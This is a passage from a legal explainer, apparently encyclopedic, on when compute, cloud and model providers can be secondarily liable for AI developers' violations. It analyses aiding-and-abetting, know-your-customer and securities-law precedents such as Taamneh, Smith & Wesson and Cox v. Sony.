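# Liability of Compute, Cloud and Model Providers for Serving Noncompliant AI Developers

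## Who supplies AI developers, and how can a supplier be liable for a customer's violation?

Many companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rent computing power from a cloud company, and many build their products on a model that another business trained. When a developer breaks the law, a regulator or an injured person may also try to hold its suppliers liable. Supplier liability rules decide when a chip seller, cloud company or model provider is legally responsible for serving a noncompliant developer, meaning an AI developer that is breaking a legal duty. Lawyers call the developer the primary violator. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's violation.

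Suppliers may be able to act as gatekeepers, private parties that can prevent a violation by withholding a service the violator needs. Governments already give other businesses this role. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in certain cases, and to banks, which must keep records and act against illicit money flows. How far the comparison holds for AI depends on what each supplier can see of its customer's work and how quickly it can cut off service.

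### The supply chain

In November 2025, the OECD described a supply chain that starts with the companies that design and make AI chips. Data-center operators install the chips in racks of servers, and cloud providers sell AI developers access to them. Each level often has only a few suppliers. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) also includes raw materials and manufacturing capacity, but the businesses that provide these are too far removed from AI developers to know much about them.

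A chip seller such as Nvidia supplies processors, usually by the thousand. It knows who ordered them and where they went, though a sale through a server maker or distributor can hide the final user. Once the chips are running in someone else's building, the seller usually cannot see what they compute. It can refuse the next order and withhold repairs or software updates, but the chips it has already delivered keep working.

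The data-center operator supplies the building, power, cooling and network connections. Some operators also own the servers, while others are more like landlords whose tenants bring their own. A landlord knows its tenant and can measure electricity use and traffic, but it may never learn who is renting time on the tenant's machines. It could cut the power within minutes, but that would stop every customer on those machines, lawful or not, and probably breach the lease.

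A compute provider, called an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider in US rules, rents out the processors on which AI models are trained and run. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are examples. A compute provider can see more of what a customer does than the chip seller or the landlord can. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers already collect customers' names, payment details, internet addresses, the type of hardware they request and the hours it runs. Providers also track power consumption and traffic between machines. They do not normally inspect customers' code or data, and their services are designed to prevent it.

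A provider can use this information to estimate how much computing a customer has done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation as the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the share of that peak in use, the number of active seconds and the number of chips. Very large users stand out because they need so many chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. That number of operations was the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

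Telling what the computing is for is harder. In an experiment Heim and colleagues describe, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs identified with 95% accuracy which of ten AI model designs a job used. They caution that researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves under tidy conditions, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each error triggers a false report to a regulator. A customer can also divide its work among several providers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main gap in a provider's records is that they cover neither the customer's use of other clouds nor the machines it owns.

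Heim and colleagues judge billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify, while a customer can fake much of the information about its identity. A provider may therefore have good evidence of how much computing it sold but poor evidence of who bought it. Closing an account is relatively easy, since the provider controls the hardware and already suspends customers for other reasons. The provider can also slow a job or reduce the number of chips while it investigates. However, it cannot currently block a single model and leave the rest of the account running without looking at the customer's code or data.

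A model provider gives other businesses access to its AI model. If customers reach the model through an interface on the provider's own servers, the provider handles every request and answer and can revoke access almost at once. But the number of requests makes them hard to monitor. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few identifiable customers behind large training runs with the many small, often automated requests that reach a deployed model, and adds that monitoring each request intrudes more on users' privacy. If the provider instead hands over the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run, it can no longer see how customers use the model, and it cannot cut them off because it cannot recall a file that a customer has copied.

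Some companies fill several of these roles. Google trains models in its own data centers and also rents computing power to Anthropic, a rival developer. When the supplier and developer are the same company, it is liable for its own violation. Heim and colleagues would still apply screening rules to such a company, so that no developer could avoid the rules by calling its computing internal.

### Three legal routes

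A developer's violation might be missing the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident to a state regulator, training a model for a foreign military laboratory that export-control law bars it from helping, or releasing a chatbot with a defect that injures its users. A compute provider would struggle to notice the missed report or the defect, because neither shows up in billing or power data. It has a better chance of noticing the work for the foreign laboratory, if the customer's name, ownership or payments reveal the connection.

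A supplier can be directly liable for breaking a rule that applies to the supplier itself. For example, a chip company that exports processors without a required license violates export law, whatever the buyer does with them. A manufacturer can also be directly liable for a dangerous product. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, cites Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. The jury acquitted the company.

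Under secondary liability, a supplier is liable for its customer's violation. Aiding and abetting, the form most relevant to AI suppliers, means knowingly giving substantial assistance to another's violation. Conspiracy requires an agreement to break the law. In copyright law, vicarious liability applies to a business that profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it does not know of the specific infringement.

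Aiding and abetting and vicarious liability both require a primary violation, unlike criminal conspiracy, which is punishable even if nobody carries out the plan. This requirement was an obstacle for Mexico when it sued American gun makers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. The Supreme Court rejected the suit in June 2025. Howe reports that Justice Jackson saw the suit's "core flaw" as Mexico's failure to tie its claims to particular violations of law or identify the dealers who committed them. Similarly, a cloud company cannot be liable for aiding and abetting the training of an AI model that many experts consider dangerous if the training breaks no law.

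A legislature can make assistance itself an offense, which makes direct and secondary liability harder to distinguish. Federal prosecutors charged the managers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, under a statute that forbids facilitating certain unlawful businesses. Just Security notes that the managers were technically convicted of their own crimes, although prosecutors had to prove much the same intent as for aiding and abetting.

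The remaining route is a separate duty to screen customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which began in banking, require a business to identify its customers, assess their risk and watch for suspicious conduct. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a version for cloud companies. They would have to verify anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, report suspicious activity and refuse unverified users service above the limit. Regulators would inspect their files. A provider that skipped the checks would break such a law even if none of its customers had committed a violation.

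A safe harbor may list the same precautions, but it works differently. It protects a supplier from liability if the supplier takes specified steps, and a supplier that ignores them loses only that protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes how this applied to Cox, an internet company that music publishers and record labels sued over its subscribers' illegal downloads. Cox could not use the safe harbor in US copyright law because it had no reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. The Supreme Court still threw out a $1 billion verdict against it in March 2026. The safe harbor was only a defense, and without it the record companies still had to prove that Cox was liable.

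Screening customers can also increase a company's risk of secondary liability. The company will sometimes find a red flag, a sign of possible wrongdoing that should prompt it to inquire before going on. If it goes on without inquiring, its own records become evidence of what it knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against screening where no law requires it.

### What the supplier must know

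Most rules on secondary liability depend on the supplier's state of mind. American courts often turn to the Model Penal Code for the basic definitions. The Code is a template for criminal statutes drafted by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The states of mind below run from least to most blameworthy.

Negligence is a failure to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. SCOTUSblog, summarizing a 2021 Supreme Court opinion, describes a negligent person as one who "should have been, but was not, aware" of the danger. A cloud provider is negligent if it rents a huge cluster to a newly formed shell company without asking who owns that company, when any careful competitor would have asked.

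Under the Code, as the American Law Institute (2021) reproduces it, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". For example, a cloud company is reckless if its compliance team warns that a customer's payments come from a sanctioned firm and a manager renews the contract without investigating. In some fields of civil law, a defendant can also be reckless if the risk was so obvious that they must have noticed it.

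In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A cloud company is willfully blind if its sales director is fairly sure that a customer is a front for a foreign military laboratory and orders staff not to collect the ownership papers. The ruling mattered well beyond patents because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), it was the first time the Court had allowed willful blindness to take the place of actual knowledge.

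Actual knowledge is awareness of the violation itself. Plaintiffs and prosecutors may prove it with circumstantial evidence. A cloud company acts with actual knowledge, for example, if it keeps the machines running after the customer's engineers tell its account manager that they are training a model for a barred laboratory.

Intent, which the Code calls purpose, means that the supplier wants the violation to happen. A cloud company acts with intent if it helps a customer split one training run across several accounts so that regulators won't notice the run's size. According to Just Security, criminal aiding and abetting typically requires intent, and knowledge with indifference is generally not enough.

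Some offenses, at the other extreme, require no guilty state of mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* places some "public welfare" or regulatory offenses in this group. A legislature could write a screening duty this way, so that a missing identity check would be a violation whatever the reason. Laws can also combine standards, for instance by imposing civil fines for careless screening and reserving prison for deliberate evasion.

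### Who may bring the case

A supplier's exposure also depends on who can enforce the law. Government agencies can investigate and impose fines, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs usually want compensation, and they can sue only where the law gives them a claim, called a private right of action.

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected claims against a supplier without deciding whether the allegations were true. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government suppresses, alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system that China used to find and torture them. They sued the company for aiding and abetting violations of international law, under a 1789 statute that lets federal courts hear such claims by foreigners. In June 2026, the Court held that only Congress may create new private claims for breaches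 of international law, and that nobody can sue over assistance to a violation unless someone can sue over the violation itself.

One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under a separate statute that does let torture victims sue. That claim failed because the statute does not mention aiding and abetting, and the majority considered that omission "enough to settle the issue". Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Kagan, agreed with the result on the torture statute but objected to treating the absence of the words "aid" and "abet" as decisive rather than as one consideration among many. The disagreement could matter for future AI legislation. Under the majority's approach, if a federal statute lets victims sue an AI developer but does not mention those who help it, victims have no claim under that statute against the developer's cloud company.

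Prosecutors do not face the same obstacle. A general federal statute makes anyone who aids a federal crime punishable as if they had committed it, so Congress need not include aiding liability in each new criminal law. But prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and they can choose to drop it. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million. FedEx went to trial, and Just Security recounts that the government dropped the case after four days without explanation.

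Which violations are pursued also depends on who can enforce the law. A late safety report may harm no identifiable person, so if the regulator does not act, probably no one else will. Users injured by a defective chatbot have strong reason to sue, and they do not have to rely on a federal statute. *Cisco* concerned claims under federal law, whereas state courts have long developed their own rules on negligence and on aiding and abetting a tort.

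## When does selling an ordinary service count as aiding and abetting?

State courts usually begin with section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. It makes a person liable if they know that someone else's conduct breaches a duty and give substantial assistance or encouragement to it. A cloud company assists every customer, and any large provider knows that some of its customers break the law. Courts have therefore had to decide what else a plaintiff must prove to show that selling an ordinary service was aiding and abetting.

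For claims of helping with a fraud or a breach of fiduciary duty, Business Law Today's *Civil Liability for Aiding and Abetting* counts four elements in some courts and potentially five or six in others. But one federal decision from 1983 has become the usual guide.

### Halberstam v. Welch

In 1980, a burglar named Bernard Welch shot and killed Michael Halberstam in Washington, D.C. Halberstam's widow sued both Welch and his partner, Linda Hamilton, who was not present at the killing. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a judgment holding Hamilton liable for the death.

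Parr (2024), in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, recounts that Welch, who lived with Hamilton, went out for about four hours most evenings to burgle houses, and that the stolen goods supplied his coin "business". Hamilton kept its books, deposited buyers' checks in her own name and falsified tax records. According to Parr, she did not know about the burglaries themselves.

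The court required three things for liability and found all three. Welch had to commit a wrongful act that caused an injury. Hamilton had to be generally aware, when she helped, that she was playing a part in something illegal or tortious. She also had to knowingly and substantially assist the violation. The court added that someone who aids one wrong may be liable for other reasonably foreseeable wrongs, so Hamilton, a bookkeeper, owed damages for a killing. A supplier can therefore owe far more in damages than it earned from the customer.

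The court weighed six factors to decide whether help is substantial. The table applies them to Hamilton and to a hypothetical compute provider serving a noncompliant developer.

| Factor | Hamilton | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Property crime for profit, which depends on someone turning loot into money | Varies: computing power is essential to training a forbidden model but irrelevant to a late incident report |
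| Amount of assistance | Handled the business's paperwork and payments | Possibly tens of thousands of chips |
| Presence at the time | Absent | Its machines do the work, but its staff usually cannot see what the work is |
| Relation to the violator | Domestic and business partner | Usually a seller at arm's length, sometimes also an investor |
| State of mind | Generally aware of a criminal enterprise | Often knows the customer but not the violation |
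| Duration | Years | Months for a training run, longer for a product it hosts |

The provider gives far more help than Hamilton did, but it has a more distant relationship with the violator and knows less. The court said that later judges should adapt the factors to new cases. Forty years later, the Supreme Court applied them to companies with billions of users.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

In 2016 Congress let American victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", and it named *Halberstam* as the legal framework. In 2017 an ISIS member attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Alassaf, sued under the new law, according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

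The family alleged that Facebook, Google and Twitter had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money. It also alleged that the companies had sold advertising around ISIS content and that their recommendation software had steered users toward it, but not that the attacker had used any of the platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the suit in May 2023.

Parr explains that the dispute was over *Halberstam*'s third element. ISIS had plainly committed a wrongful act, and the companies were generally aware that it used their services. But the Court held that they had not given knowing and substantial assistance, which it understood as a conscious and culpable choice to take part in someone else's wrong. General availability weighed against liability because offering everyone the same service does not indicate such a choice, and the companies gave ISIS no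 special treatment or encouragement. The Court also wanted to protect other services that criminals use, such as telephones and email.

The Court put knowledge and assistance on a sliding scale, so strong proof of one can make up for weaker proof of the other. A plaintiff who shows only slight help needs strong evidence that the helper meant to take part, but a court can more readily infer that intent when the help is direct and extraordinary. This could matter for cloud companies that host frontier training runs, since few suppliers give a single customer as much help. But the Court required assistance with the particular wrong and rejected liability for assisting an "enterprise" at large, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. The helper need not know every detail of the plan. Still, if a developer's offense is concealing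 a safety incident, the chips it rented may have contributed nothing to the concealment, even if they contributed a great deal to the model.

Anyone with a credit card can rent a few cloud processors, much as anyone can open a Twitter account, but customers who want tens of thousands usually negotiate a contract, and the provider may build a cluster for them. A New York federal court relied on a similar difference in *Zobay v. MTN Group* (2023), in which terrorism victims sued two telecommunications companies. According to Parr, the plaintiffs alleged that MTN had formed a joint venture with a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, hidden the agreement behind a codename and procured embargoed American technology. The court let the claim against MTN proceed, partly because MTN did not offer these services to the public. It dismissed the claim against Huawei, which had allegedly also evaded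 sanctions, because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough assistance to link the company to the attacks. A cloud company that negotiates a contract therefore loses the defense that its service is generally available, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim.

### Would a legal duty to screen change the result?

The family in *Taamneh* also complained that the platforms had done too little to find and remove ISIS accounts. Tort law does not usually hold people liable for failing to prevent a wrong, even when they easily could have, unless they had a separate duty to act, as parents do toward their children. The Court said the family's argument might have been stronger if they had identified an independent tort duty to remove the content, but they had not.

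A statute requiring compute providers to screen their customers might supply this missing duty, depending first on what it required. If the law only required providers to verify identities and keep records, a provider that skipped those steps would not have breached a duty to stop serving the customer. A plaintiff would have a better argument if the law required the provider to refuse service. Even then, the provider could argue that it owed that duty to the regulator, not to the people the developer injured.

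A provider can also breach a duty to act without knowingly helping anyone, as when it breaks a screening law by carelessly losing a customer's ownership papers. The Court also said in *Taamneh* that even if the platforms had owed a duty, their inaction was too distant from the attack to count as knowing and substantial assistance.

Banks offer a partial test, because American law already requires them to screen customers. In *Siegel v. HSBC* (2019), victims of al-Qaeda bombings sued HSBC for serving a Saudi bank that HSBC knew had ties to al-Qaeda. HSBC had allegedly helped the Saudi bank move hundreds of millions of dollars in ways designed to avoid American monitoring. But the appeals court in New York rejected the claim. It found no plausible allegation that HSBC knew it was playing a role in terrorism, and noted that HSBC had ended the relationship ten months before the attacks.

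Plaintiffs have done better where a bank did more than neglect its checks. In *King v. Habib Bank* (2022), the bank allegedly put known terrorists on a list of customers who received less scrutiny, and twice promised New York's regulator reforms that it did not carry out. In *Bonacasa v. Standard Chartered* (2023), American officials had shown the bank evidence that its customer, a Pakistani fertilizer company, supplied the material in 80% of the homemade bombs used against American troops in Afghanistan. The bank then allegedly made the company a special loan to increase production of that material. Parr reports that the trial courts let both cases go forward, and that the *Bonacasa* court confirmed its decision after *Taamneh*. These were rulings on the plaintiffs' allegations, before any trial.

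On this evidence, a screening law would not by itself make a careless cloud company liable for aiding and abetting. Its larger effect would be to make the company collect information about its customers. If the company then learned that a developer was breaking the law and added that developer to a list of customers exempt from further checks, a plaintiff would have evidence much like that in *King*. A legislature that wanted to let victims sue over poor screening would do better to say so in the statute.

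### Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

A supplier further up the chain has an additional defense, because it may not know who its product reaches. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Mexico's suit against seven American gun makers. The makers sell to wholesale distributors, who sell to retail dealers, and a small minority of dealers allegedly make most of the sales to traffickers. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse of their products. Mexico tried to use an exception for makers that knowingly violate gun-sales laws, including by aiding and abetting someone else's violation.

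Mexico alleged that the gun makers knowingly supplied rogue dealers, failed to control their distributors and dealers, and designed guns to appeal to drug cartels. One model, for example, carried a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that these allegations were not enough to show aiding and abetting. She wrote that aiding and abetting usually concerns a specific wrongful act, and that a plaintiff who instead complains of a whole category of wrongdoing must show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" assistance. Failing to act is rarely enough without an independent duty to act, and a merchant is not liable merely for knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods.

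Mexico had not identified particular sales, named the rogue dealers, or explained how the makers would know what individual dealers were doing two levels down the supply chain. At most, it had plausibly alleged indifference. Justice Kagan compared this with *Taamneh*, where the platforms' relationship with ISIS had been "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" (extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

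A chip company that sells through distributors and server makers is in much the same position as the gun makers. A cloud company is easier to sue because it usually contracts with the developer directly, so a plaintiff could name the customer, the contract and the dates the machines ran. But Justice Kagan also doubted whether selling to *known* rogue dealers could ever be aiding and abetting "without more", since the gun makers treated those dealers like any others. A cloud company that knowingly serves a noncompliant developer on its standard terms would rely heavily on that remark.

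The Court was especially reluctant to base liability on omissions in an already highly regulated industry. It also gave no weight to the makers' failure to use serial numbers that criminals cannot erase, which federal law does not require. A cloud company that had made every check required by a screening statute could use this reasoning in its defense, arguing that the legislature had decided how much screening was enough.

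The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) objects that the line between action and inaction depends on how one describes the facts. Hitting a pedestrian is an action, but a driver could describe it as a failure to brake. Likewise, supplying a rogue dealer is an action, but a company with a long record of selling to everyone can describe it as a failure to change its routine. An individual who sells a gun to a criminal usually has no such record. The objection is especially strong for cloud computing, where one could say either that a provider failed to close an account or that it supplied electricity, processors and technical support to a lawbreaker every hour for three months.

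The *Harvard Law Review* comment also argues that Congress did not mean to import this rule into the gun statute, since that statute, unlike the terrorism statute in *Taamneh*, does not refer to a common-law case. The Volokh Conspiracy, by contrast, considers the decision correct. The Court reasoned that Mexico's reading of the exception would have eliminated most of the protection Congress gave gun makers.

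No equivalent statute protects AI suppliers, so they cannot use that last argument. In her separate opinion, Justice Jackson left open whether the gun makers' practices might be aiding and abetting under a different statute or the common law. But the Court drew its three principles from general aiding-and-abetting law, not the gun statute, so a judge hearing a case against a cloud company would probably start from the same principles.

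### Cox v. Sony

The gun makers could say they did not know which dealers were breaking the law. Cox, an internet company with about 6 million subscribers, had much more specific information. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Cox was liable for its subscribers' illegal music downloads. Over about two years, a firm working for the record companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet connection that someone had used to infringe copyright.

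Cox warned and suspended subscribers, who could lose service after 13 notices. The record companies pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. A jury found Cox liable for willfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. The appeals court set aside the damages and part of the verdict, but agreed that supplying a service to someone known to be using it for infringement was culpable enough for contributory liability, the form of secondary liability at issue.

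The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), for example, two companies had promoted their file-sharing software as a tool for copying protected music and films.
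- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder did not meet this test in 1984, because owners could lawfully record a television program to watch later.

Cox had discouraged infringement, and it had not tailored its service to infringement, since most people use the internet for other things. If courts applied the same test to compute providers, very few would be liable. Processors have many lawful uses, so a plaintiff would usually need proof of encouragement, such as a salesperson promising that a developer could use the service to hide a training run from regulators. Supplying software whose only use was to disguise the size of training runs might also be enough, but building a custom cluster would not, because that tailors the service to the customer rather than to the violation.

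Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but saw no good reason for the majority to limit liability to two routes. She pointed out that the Court in *Grokster* had expressly preserved other fault-based common-law rules, which include aiding and abetting. She also argued that the decision made the copyright safe harbor obsolete, because a company that faces no realistic risk of liability does not need protection. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, Cox could sell a connection without liability to a customer who said that another company had cut him off for years of piracy.

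Justice Sotomayor reached the same result by reasoning that is more useful to someone suing a cloud company. Under the Restatement, the law can treat a person as intending a result if they went ahead while substantially certain that it would follow. Cox did not have that kind of knowledge about any individual. A notice identified a connection but not which member of a household had used it, and some connections belonged to smaller internet companies with thousands of customers of their own. A cloud company, by contrast, often knows which developer rents a cluster. If a regulator told it that this developer was using the cluster for an illegal training run, it would have most of the knowledge that Cox lacked. Under Justice Sotomayor's approach, the company could then be liable if it kept providing the service, whereas under the majority's it would be liable only if it had encouraged the violation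 or designed a service for it.

### How far does Cox reach beyond copyright?

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the decision may rule out all aiding-and-abetting claims in copyright. A musician who sued a cloud company for hosting a developer that trained on pirated songs would then have to prove that the company induced the infringement, tailored its service to it, or is vicariously liable. The Congressional Research Service expects cases against AI companies whose users create infringing material to become harder to win, and notes that Congress could amend the Copyright Act if it dislikes the result.

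The limit to two routes probably does not extend far beyond intellectual property. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) traces it to the Court's long effort to align copyright with patent law, where the statute describes both routes. Most other fields have no such model. Where Congress has expressly made aiding and abetting unlawful, as it did for terrorism, courts must apply the statute. State courts also define their own states' torts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot, a federal judge applying Florida law let an aiding claim against Google proceed.

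Two parts of the reasoning in *Cox* may apply more widely. First, citing *Central Bank*, a 1994 securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that when Congress wants secondary liability, it ordinarily creates it expressly. The Court was unwilling to expand the judge-made exceptions, and it showed the same attitude in *Cisco* three months later. Second, the majority repeated that knowing about a violation and doing too little to stop it does not prove intent. The Court had said something close to this in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, so *Cox* will be persuasive even where its two-part test does not apply.

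Commentators are less sure how the rule will work in practice. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann can imagine lawyers using the decision in disputes over AI systems that go wrong in ways nobody designed. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* warns that the rule, though simple to state, may be complex to apply, and criticizes the Court for giving lower courts too little guidance.

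### Criminal aiding and abetting

The general federal statute on aiding a crime is 18 U.S.C. § 2, and the leading modern case on it is *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). After a drug deal ended in gunfire, prosecutors accused Justus Rosemond of either firing the gun or helping whoever did. The Supreme Court held that an aider must take an affirmative act to further the crime and intend to facilitate it. Someone who actively participates in a crime while knowing all its elements has that intent, but only if they learn the facts early enough to have a realistic chance to walk away.

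The timing rule suits cloud computing. A provider that discovers a customer's crime after the training run is over has not aided it, but one that discovers it halfway through can still stop. Rosemond, however, took part in the deal himself rather than selling to someone who did. In a footnote, the Court declined to say whether a gun-store owner would be guilty if he sold a weapon to a criminal, knowing but not caring how it would be used. A cloud company that keeps serving a customer it knows to be committing a crime would be in that position. *Smith & Wesson* suggests that the company would usually have to do more than sell to count as aiding and abetting.

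*Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) shows what, beyond an ordinary sale, can make a seller criminally liable. The Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiring with a customer, Dr. John Tate, who practiced in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people and supplied morphine to addicts and dealers. The Court has since used the case to illustrate aiding and abetting as well.

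An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939, Direct Sales was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It advertised 50% discounts on bulk orders. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source. About 27% of the 204 convicted doctors were its customers, although they could have ordered from more than 1,350 wholesalers. At the bureau's request, the company stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets, but it kept offering lots of 1,000.

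The type of product affected how much these facts proved. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court had ruled for merchants who sold sugar, cans and similar goods to illegal distillers, because the evidence did not show that the merchants knew of the distillers' conspiracy. Anyone may buy sugar, so a large order or aggressive selling may be ordinary business. Morphine was a restricted drug with a small lawful market, so the same facts could prove that the seller knew about the crime and wanted it to continue.

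The appeals court in the Mexican case had found the gun makers' conduct "remarkably analogous" to that of Direct Sales, a drug company. Justice Kagan disagreed because Direct Sales had used special discounts to cultivate one identifiable lawbreaker, whereas Mexico accused the gun makers of selling to everyone on the same terms.

For AI suppliers, the comparison is weakest on order size, because there is no benchmark for a normal order equivalent to 400 tablets a year. A lawful frontier developer may need tens of thousands of chips, and demand grows quickly, so a huge order is weak evidence on its own. It is stronger evidence when it does not fit the customer, for example when a company with no staff, product or revenue wants a cluster that only a handful of laboratories could use. Discounts are also weak evidence, since cloud companies routinely give them to large customers.

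Computing power for an ordinary domestic customer also resembles sugar more than morphine. Advanced chips that require an export license are closer to morphine, because the law already limits who may receive them. But order size can only help to prove violations that involve the amount or destination of computing. It might be evidence of an unreported training run above a legal threshold or of a hidden foreign buyer, but not that a developer misled a regulator about a safety test.

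A screening law could therefore matter more in a criminal case than under the tort rule on omissions. If customers needed approval to rent computing power above a set limit, computing above that limit would become a restricted good, and an unexplained order for it would be stronger evidence of what the provider knew. However, Justice Rutledge cautioned in a footnote that sellers may have fairly broad latitude to keep selling to a buyer whose illegal purpose they know, so long as they do not stimulate or encourage the purchases.

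A provider that helped a customer get around the restriction would be harder to excuse. In 1939 Tate ordered 1,000 half-grain tablets and 100 quarter-grain tablets on one form. Direct Sales sent the 1,000 and advised him to order the other 100 on a separate form, with a sticker suggesting he anticipate his future needs. A cloud company that told a customer to divide an order between two accounts to keep each below a reporting limit would give prosecutors similar evidence of intent, even if the order was not unusually large.

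## How does securities law treat those who help a fraud?

When a public company deceives its investors, it often has help. A bank may arrange a transaction, an accountant may approve the figures, and a supplier may sign a contract that makes the company's sales look better than they are. Until 1994, American investors could sue these helpers for aiding and abetting. Now only the government can bring such claims under federal securities law, but Congress has made them easier to prove.

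### Central Bank and the silence rule

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal ban on securities fraud, forbids deception in connection with buying or selling securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) implements it through Rule 10b-5. Section 10(b) does not mention private lawsuits, but courts began to allow them in the 1940s and later let investors sue those who helped a fraud. Under that old rule, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Securities Fraud Liability of Secondary Actors* (2011), investors had to prove a primary violation, substantial assistance, and some level of knowledge on the helper's part, such as recklessness.

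The Supreme Court ended these suits in *Central Bank of Denver, N. A. v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994). A public authority had sold bonds to pay for improvements at a real-estate development. The bonds were secured by land that had to be worth at least 160% of the outstanding debt. Central Bank, the bond trustee, suspected that the land was worth less, but after talking to the authority it postponed the independent appraisal it was considering. The authority then became insolvent, and bondholders sued the bank for recklessly aiding a fraud. A cloud company would be in a similar position if it doubted a customer's ownership papers but agreed not to check them until after the training run.

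The Court rejected the claim 5–4 because section 10(b) does not mention aiding and abetting. Congress had expressly imposed such liability in other laws, so the Court concluded that Congress had not intended to impose it here. As a result, private plaintiffs usually cannot sue for aiding and abetting under a federal statute that does not mention it. The Court also noted that investors must have relied on the defendant's deception, and they cannot rely on help they don't know about.

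The SEC had argued for the bondholders. Coffee (2009), in *Testimony of Professor John C. Coffee, Jr*, told a Senate subcommittee that the decision had created an anomaly, because a person could be criminally liable for helping a securities fraud but owe its victims nothing in a private suit.

### What Congress gave the SEC

The Court's reasoning also threatened the SEC's cases against helpers, since the SEC was enforcing the same statute, which did not mention aiding and abetting. In 1995 Congress passed what is now section 20(e) of the Exchange Act, which allowed the SEC, but not investors, to sue anyone who "knowingly" gave substantial assistance to a violation.

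In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress added the words "or recklessly" to section 20(e). The section now covers anyone who "knowingly or recklessly provides substantial assistance" and makes the helper liable to the same extent as the person they helped (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). Hamilton (2012) recounts on a securities-law blog that House negotiators also voted to let investors sue helpers, but the Senate refused and offered the GAO study instead.

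The added words matter because helpers often have warning signs of a fraud rather than proof. On facts like those in *Central Bank*, the SEC would no longer have to show that the bank knew of the fraud, but it would still have to show that postponing an appraisal was substantial assistance.

### When does a helper become a primary violator?

Investors could still sue anyone who had committed the fraud themselves, so after 1994 they argued that helpers were primary violators too. The Supreme Court limited this strategy in two cases and then partly restored it in a third.

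In *Stoneridge* (2008), investors in Charter, a cable company, argued that two of its suppliers had joined a scheme to defraud them. Charter was about to miss its financial targets, so it arranged to pay the suppliers $20 too much for each cable box, and they returned the money by buying advertising from Charter. Charter counted the advertising as revenue but spread the cost of the boxes over later years.

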